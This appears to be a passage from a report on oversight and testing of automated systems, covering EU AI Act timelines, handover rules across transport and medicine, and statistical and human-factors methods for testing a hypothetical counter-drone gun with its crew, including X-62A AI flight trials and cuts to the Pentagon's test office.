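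The item on automation bias is the weakest. A provider can meet much of it with a warning and a training course, yet experienced radiologists have followed wrong software suggestions that they were free to reject. Because the item's wording is general, technical standards could require tests with planted errors without a change in the law.

Article 14 doesn't apply to high-risk systems yet. It was due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include education and employment. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* gives 2 August 2028 for AI built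 into products that already have their own EU safety laws.

The Act has little direct effect on the other systems described here. It excludes military uses, so it wouldn't cover the airfield's gun. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars, aircraft or ships' equipment, but the EU must take its requirements into account when it writes rules for those fields. EASA's rulemaking project, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, is a response to that duty.

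The original Act covered medical devices directly, which would make 2028 the relevant date for an AI-based insulin pump. In December 2025, however, the European Commission proposed covering medical devices indirectly, like cars and aircraft. A pump that uses an ordinary control formula may not count as AI, even though its user faces the same alarms at night.

### The four fields compared

The time a machine can safely wait for a person differs between fields, so the ten-second rule for cars would work poorly in aviation, shipping or medicine. The order of events transfers better. The machine detects that it is near its limit, alerts a particular person, keeps the situation safe while that person prepares, and enters a tested fallback state if nobody responds.

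| | Road | Aviation | Shipping | Medicine (the MiniMed 670G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds control | The system while it drives, with a user on standby at Level 3 | The pilots, with AI that assists them or acts under their oversight | One human master, aboard or on land, even if software steers | The patient, while the pump adjusts the background dose |
| What triggers a handover | The end of the design domain, or a fault | A fault, bad sensor data or the pilot's choice | A departure from the envelope, an emergency or the master's choice | Missing readings, a dose at its limit for too long, or very high glucose |
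| Time to respond | At least 10 seconds under Regulation 157, except after a severe failure | No single figure | "Ample time", with no figure | Up to 90 minutes on a steady dose in most cases |
| Fallback state | A stop, preferably in a safe place | The crew fly by hand and land; some small aircraft land themselves | A prepared state, such as holding position | A steady dose, then the patient's programmed doses |
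| Who approves the system | National approval authorities in Europe; the government in Britain | EASA in Europe, the FAA in the United States | The flag state or an organisation it recognises | The FDA in the United States, an independent assessment body in the EU |
| Status in December 2026 | Regulation 157 in force; Regulation 185 expected in January 2027; Britain's full scheme planned for late 2027 | Existing certification rules in force; AI rules still proposals | Voluntary since July 2026; mandatory code expected in 2032 | Device approval compulsory; FDA closed-loop guidance not binding |

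## Testing the machine and its operators together

Whoever approves the airfield's gun, a driverless car or an insulin pump needs evidence that it works with the people who will use it, which separate tests of the machine and the people don't provide. The gun's software may recognise drones well, and the crew may spot them well on a screen, but the crew may still approve a wrong target because the software proposed it. The commander therefore needs to test the gun, the display, the written order and the crew together.

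### From paper to the field

Testers usually start with cheap, harmless methods and move towards realistic ones.

| Stage | At the airfield | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis on paper | Engineers list every exchange between the gun and the operator and work out how each could fail | Missing information, unclear roles, steps that take too long in total | How often anything fails, and failures nobody imagines |
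| Simulation | The software faces thousands of invented attacks | Rare combinations of conditions | Anything the simulator gets wrong, such as the effect of dirt on a lens |
| Trials with real operators | Crews work full shifts at the real controls while a computer supplies the drones | Confusing displays, slow decisions, automation bias | The effects of fear, or of months in which nothing happens |
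| Live trials | The gun fires at target drones over a range | Faults in sensors, links and moving parts | Rare failures, because each trial is expensive, and tricks the enemy hasn't used yet |
| Monitoring after fielding | The unit records engagements, overrides and near misses | Changes in the enemy, the equipment and the crew's habits | Errors nobody notices |

The stages can overlap. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) plans tests of a neural network that flies a wingman aircraft behind a leader. In one option, a computer signal replaces the leader, so there is no leader aircraft to hit if the network fails, and a safety pilot can take over at any time. The airfield could similarly test a real gun with an empty magazine against simulated drones.

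Later stages also check the earlier ones. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a program that warns test pilots of danger early enough for them to abort a manoeuvre. Its developers calibrate the warnings on simulated flights. If the real aircraft responded more slowly than the simulated one, the warnings might come too late, and tests in the simulator alone would not reveal the problem.

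### Finding failures before anyone builds the system

In December 2025, Larwood and colleagues published a method for finding failures between people and machines at the design stage, when changes are still cheap. It has five steps:

1. Draw a diagram of the work, with one lane for the person and one for the machine. Each follows its own loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, possibly at a very different speed from the other.
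2. Mark every point where one passes something to the other.
3. Apply general lists of possible failures to each exchange.
4. Reword each failure to fit the particular system.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

The paired loops come from earlier work by other researchers. Larwood and colleagues add the lists, which they call "lenses", and the tracing. One lens concerns the person, who may use the machine's output as the designer intended, misuse it, abuse it or ignore it. Another consists of six questions about the machine. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to the airfield.

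| Property | Question | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How likely is an acceptable answer? | The software often takes birds for drones |
| Bias | Do the bad answers follow a pattern? | It mislabels one model of friendly drone again and again |
| Variability | Does the same input always get the same answer? | The planning agent ranks the same threats differently each time |
| Stability | Can a small change in the input change the answer a lot? | A drone hovering near the 300-metre ceiling keeps appearing on the target list and vanishing from it |
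| Uncertainty | Does the machine take account of doubt and report it? | The screen shows "drone" with no sign of how confident the software is |
| Robustness | Does performance decline gently near the edge of the envelope? | Recognition collapses in light fog |

Tracing a failure shows where the design makes it worse and where the design could absorb it. The flickering target list could waste the operator's 40 seconds. The flickering would stop if the software added a drone to the list only when it dropped below 280 metres and removed it only when it climbed above 300.

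Larwood and colleagues demonstrate the method on their hypothetical software for air traffic control. They derive three failures from one interaction, in which the controller looks at a proposed landing order. The order may keep changing, the controller may be unable to understand it, or understanding it may take too long. They suggest that unusual data, or a program that overreacts to small changes, could cause the second failure. One controller might then start ignoring the software, while another might accept its proposals without understanding them. Distinguishing these reactions is useful because telling controllers to trust the software more would help with the first but make the second worse.

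The example shows that the method can produce a plausible list of risks. Nobody has yet compared such a list with the failures of a real system, so it is unclear how many of those failures the method would miss. Larwood and colleagues don't claim that their lenses are complete.

They also want the analysis to cover the whole range of conditions in which the system will work, but they give no way to measure coverage. Software testers partly solve this problem by choosing trials that include every possible pair of settings. Suppose five conditions matter at the airfield (light, weather, number of drones, friendly traffic and quality of the link) and each has three settings. There are 243 combinations, but 11 well-chosen trials can include every pair, such as "fog" with "weak link". These trials can still miss a failure that needs fog, a weak link and a friendly drone together, so testers should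 add the triple combinations that worry them most.

### How many clean trials are enough?

To learn how often a failure will happen, testers have to count failures over repeated trials, because analysis can't establish the rate. They need more trials than most people expect.

Suppose the gun fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record still leaves plausible, testers set this chance at 5 percent:

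(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 95 percent confidence, the true failure rate is no higher than about 3 ÷ n.

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 14 | About 1 in 5 |
| 30 | About 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The first row matches a real series of tests in September 2024, when engineers tried out a safety filter on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for research. A human pilot flew the aircraft and at times deliberately pushed against the limits. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the filter passed all 14 test points. This is good evidence that the filter works on a real jet. But 14 passes can't statistically rule out a failure rate of nearly 20 percent, even if the test points were a fair sample of everything the filter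 will face. The real rate may be far lower, and the engineers' mathematics is better evidence for that than the number of passes.

To claim that the gun fails less than once in 1,000 engagements, the commander would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. At 20 live trials a day, that would take 150 days. If the gun fails once, the requirement rises to about 4,700 trials with no second failure. If engineers repair the fault, they have a new version of the gun, so strictly the count restarts from zero.

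Independence between trials is also hard to achieve. If ten drones attack through the same fog on the same evening, counting them as ten independent trials overstates the evidence, because they all faced the same conditions. The trials also have to resemble real use, which is difficult when an enemy will look for conditions that nobody tested.

A simulator can run 3,000 trials overnight, but the result applies only to the simulated gun. Repeated trials are best reserved for what engineers can't establish another way. If a metal stop keeps the barrel from turning west, inspecting the stop gives better evidence of that limit than thousands of firings. The recognition software has no such physical limit, so engineers have to measure its reliability in trials.

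### When both miss the same error

An operator who checks the machine should reduce the number of trials needed to trust the pair, because a wrong shot requires both to make a mistake. As with Ghanem's AI checkers, the operator helps less if the operator's and machine's mistakes tend to coincide.

If the software picks a wrong target once in 100 cases and the operator misses 30 percent of errors, 3 wrong targets in every 1,000 cases get through. That assumes the software's errors are no harder to catch than errors in general. But the software is most likely to fail when the picture is blurred or the drone is an unfamiliar type, and those cases are hard for the operator too. If the operator misses 80 percent of the software's errors, 8 wrong targets in every 1,000 cases get through. The approval step then prevents only two of every ten errors, although anyone who had tested it with easy planted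 errors would have expected it to prevent seven.

Testers can avoid this trap by using the machine's own mistakes. They run the software on recorded tracks, collect the cases it gets wrong, mix them with cases it gets right, and give the set to crews. The proportion of errors matters because a crew that meets one in every second case will check more carefully than it would on a quiet night. At the real rate of one error in 100 cases, a test with 100 errors needs 10,000 cases. At 20 seconds each, that is about 56 hours of tedious work, but several crews could share it, and it costs less than firing the gun.

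The crew will also overrule the machine when it is right. Suppose the machine makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases, and an operator catches 7 of them but wrongly refuses 2 percent of the 990 correct proposals. Those refusals add about 20 mistakes, so the operator and machine together make about 23, compared with 10 for the machine alone. Whether that is a worse result depends on the harm each mistake does. Wrongly refusing a shot may let a hostile drone through, while a wrong shot may kill a friendly pilot. Testers should therefore report wrong refusals and wrong approvals separately and let the commander weigh them.

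### Are people and AI better together?

In experiments, a person and a machine together often do worse than the machine alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

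The same researchers have since built a version that updates itself. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, and shares almost no studies with the earlier version.

| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 results from 106 experiments | 1,955 results from 420 papers |
| Together, compared with people alone | Better (g = 0.64) | Better (g = 0.53) |
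| Together, compared with the better of the two alone | Worse (g = −0.23) | Worse (g = −0.35) |

AI usually helped people, but on average the better of the two working alone scored higher than both together. The newer figure for this comparison is based on only 171 results, because most studies never measured the AI by itself. An army that also skipped this test could find that software improves its crews' performance without discovering that the software would do better alone.

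Two experiments from the 2024 analysis suggest a reason. They used the same design and an AI with the same accuracy.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who were good at the task could apparently tell when to overrule the AI, while people who were bad at it overruled the AI at the wrong times. The wider data fit this explanation. When people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination fell well short of the AI alone (g = −0.54).

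At the airfield, the software is probably better at following small objects across the sky, and the operator is more likely to know about an unannounced helicopter. It would make sense to divide the work accordingly, instead of having the operator second-guess every track. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate subtasks in advance. Their results leaned towards a benefit but were too uncertain to be strong evidence. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results on both comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is a correlation, because experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

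In the 2024 analysis, adding an explanation of the AI's advice made no detectable difference, but in the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Newer AI may give more useful explanations, or the studies may differ in other ways, so the airfield should test its own display with and without explanations.

All of these figures call for caution. AI agents searched for the 2026 studies, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. Results also varied enormously between experiments. Most importantly for a weapon, an average score gives every error the same weight. A crew that slightly lowers overall accuracy but prevents the worst mistakes may be well worth including, and the law or the need for someone to answer for a strike may require a person anyway. The evidence does show that adding a person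 doesn't always help. The airfield should therefore run the same scenarios with the machine alone, the crew alone and both together, using different crews so that nobody has seen the answers.

Most of the pooled experiments involve one person and a stream of separate questions. Teams that work together over time are more like an airfield crew, but there is less evidence about them, and most of the 76 experiments in the review that Tsamados and colleagues cite took place in laboratories. In a typical example from 2018, Nathan McNeese and colleagues had 30 teams of three fly a simulated reconnaissance drone. In ten teams, the pilot was a computer program that exchanged typed messages with two human teammates. Those teams scored about as well overall as teams with a novice human pilot but photographed targets less efficiently, and teams with an expert pilot did best. With ten teams in each group,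 the experiment could detect only fairly large differences, but it shows why testers should measure more than the overall score, which did not reveal the lower efficiency at photographing targets.

### An AI pilot with a safety pilot aboard

The X-62A has been used for some of the most realistic public tests of a person supervising a machine in dangerous conditions. DARPA and the US Air Force began with simulated dogfights between AI and a human pilot, then had AI agents fly the real aircraft 21 times from December 2022 to September 2023. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that safety pilots were aboard and could disconnect the AI independently.

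In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The testers began with defensive manoeuvres, moved to offensive ones and ended with the aircraft flying nose to nose, within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to use the switch during the dogfights. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), the team also tested whether the AI kept to training rules for combat and to limits on where it could use weapons, because there was not yet a formal method for proving that it would.

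If the aircraft closed on each other at 1,200 miles per hour, they would have covered 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot could hardly notice an error, decide and take over in that time. Much of the safety must therefore have come from the gradual build-up and from automatic protection against collisions, with the switch as a last resort. An unused switch shows only that no pilot saw a need to intervene. Testers would have to create faults on purpose, at a safe height and distance, to find out whether an intervention would have worked.

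The flights also can't show that the failure rate is low. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the trials, so the 21 flights tested more than one version of the system. Even 21 flawless flights by an unchanged system would leave a failure rate of about 13 percent plausible. The trials were still valuable because they showed that a learning-based controller could fly violent manoeuvres near another aircraft, and they exposed problems that the engineers could fix.

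Later flights have filled some of the gaps. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that the aircraft had not yet used real-world sensors or faced jamming and uncooperative opponents. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the AI used live data from an infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts over eight flights. Those flights tested the AI with a real sensor, but not against an enemy trying to deceive that sensor. DARPA (2026) reports that an AI agent has also flown a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit, with a pilot in the cockpit who could switch between human and AI control. The programme's manager said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform in real war and how far people can trust it there.

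The US Test Pilot School is also testing trust by measuring how far pilots rely on the AI to fight at close range while they manage the wider battle, according to Defence Connect, and it has used simulators to compare what pilots and the AI would do. This work is closer to a test of the team than the dogfights were, because it examines what the pilot does when the AI is flying well.

### Military guidance and the office that checks

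Under Pentagon guidance, testers evaluate the crew together with the machine. DoD Manual 5000.101 (December 2024) covers operational tests of autonomous and AI-enabled systems, in which ordinary military users operate the system in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's digital and AI office has a separate framework for testing "human-systems integration", the fit between a system and the people who use it. Testers commonly measure that fit with task results and questionnaires about workload, ease of use and trust.

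The questionnaires are useful for finding a screen that exhausts people, but they are a poor guide to whether trust is justified, because a crew with automation bias will also report high trust. At the airfield, testers should compare each operator's answers with what that operator did when the software was wrong. High trust would be reassuring in an operator who caught most of the errors, but in one who missed most of them it would be a reason to change the display or the training.

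People also have to enforce the guidance. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983, after scandals over weapons that failed in the field. The armed services run most tests of their own weapons, and the office independently checks whether those tests are realistic and what the results mean. *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), a budget document from the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name), shows $336.1 million for the office in fiscal 2026 and a request for $112.4 million in 2027, a cut of two-thirds. A draft spending bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would provide slightly more, $127.4 million. Meanwhile, the Arms Control Association notes that the Senate committee's draft defence bill would give the office new duties to test autonomous systems.

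The staff cuts came first, in May 2025, when Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons (Military Times, 2025). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the source of the figures below.

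| | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 in May 2025 | 30 in June 2025, 45 in January 2026 |
| Weapon programmes under the office's oversight | 265 in fiscal 2024 | 173 in fiscal 2025 |

A letter from two Democratic critics in Congress gives a higher original number of civilian posts, 126. By the lower count, the office had about three programmes per civilian post before the cut. Cutting to 30 posts without shortening the list of programmes would have raised that to nearly nine. The shorter list and 15 restored posts brought it down to about four. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, which supports part of Hegseth's case. It also found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

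According to the letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), the testing office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 efforts in a faster purchasing route for rapid prototyping and fielding as of February 2026. If the Army bought the truck-hunting drone that way, nobody outside the Army might check whether its test square had any farm trucks in it. The senior officials who review the drone under the autonomous weapons directive would then depend on the judgment of the service that wants to field it.

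Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the office has also removed all its public reports from its website. The annual reports had described serious faults in particular weapons without revealing secrets. The services can't provide independent oversight of themselves, and that independence is most valuable for systems whose failures are rare and hard to see. Cutting an oversight office can still save money and time if it duplicates the services' own work.

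### Why an update reopens the test

Test results apply to the software version that was tested. Engineers once changed a weapon's software every few years, so results from a long series of trials could stay valid for most of that time. AI systems change much faster. The Air Force Research Laboratory says engineers exchanged the X-62A's AI software in minutes between tests, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* describes a team that added outside software, safety constraints and new hardware within three months. That speed is an advantage on a research aircraft with a safety pilot, but it would make the airfield's gun hard to test. If engineers retrained the gun's recognition software every month and wanted 3,000 clean trials of each version, they would need to run about 100 trials a day.

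Neural networks are especially hard to test after a change because their parts aren't separate. In ordinary software, a programmer who corrects the map display can usually show that the aiming code is unchanged. But retraining a network to recognise a new drone can alter how it responds to every other object, including ones it used to get right. A system that keeps learning in the field has this problem each time it updates.

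An update that improves the machine can also make the team perform worse. Gagan Bansal and colleagues demonstrated this in 2019 in experiments where people learned when to rely on an AI's advice. Suppose the gun's old software makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases, all in fog. The crew has learned to be suspicious in fog and catches 9. A new version makes only 5 errors, but they occur in clear weather, where the crew has stopped checking carefully and catches 2. The number of errors that get through rises from 1 to 3, which a test of the software alone would not reveal.

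Testers can reduce the work without pretending that nothing has changed:

- Keep the firm limits, such as the sector and the cap on rounds, in a runtime monitor that the update doesn't touch.
- Replay a stored set of scenarios on every new version, including each failure that has ever occurred. Directive 3000.09 also requires separate tests of any new operating state that a change creates.
- Run the new version beside the old one for some weeks with no control over the gun, and study the cases where they disagree.
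- Give the crew those same cases, and tell them where the new version is weaker as well as where it has improved.

If engineers keep adjusting the software until it passes the same stored scenarios, it may end up suited to those scenarios more than to the job, so testers need to hold some back and replace them regularly.

Monitoring has to cover what the tests leave open, but it is slow to detect rare failures. If the gun engages 500 drones a year and its error rate doubles from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, expected errors rise from one every two years to one a year. It would take a long time to be confident that the rate had changed. The unit can instead watch more frequent signs, such as how often the radar and camera disagree, how long operators take to decide, and how often they overrule the machine. Larwood and colleagues likewise suggest watching for unusual patterns in what operators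 accept. If overrides fall from 5 percent to 1 percent after an update, either the software has improved or the crew has stopped checking. The commander could plant a few errors during the next shift to help find out which.
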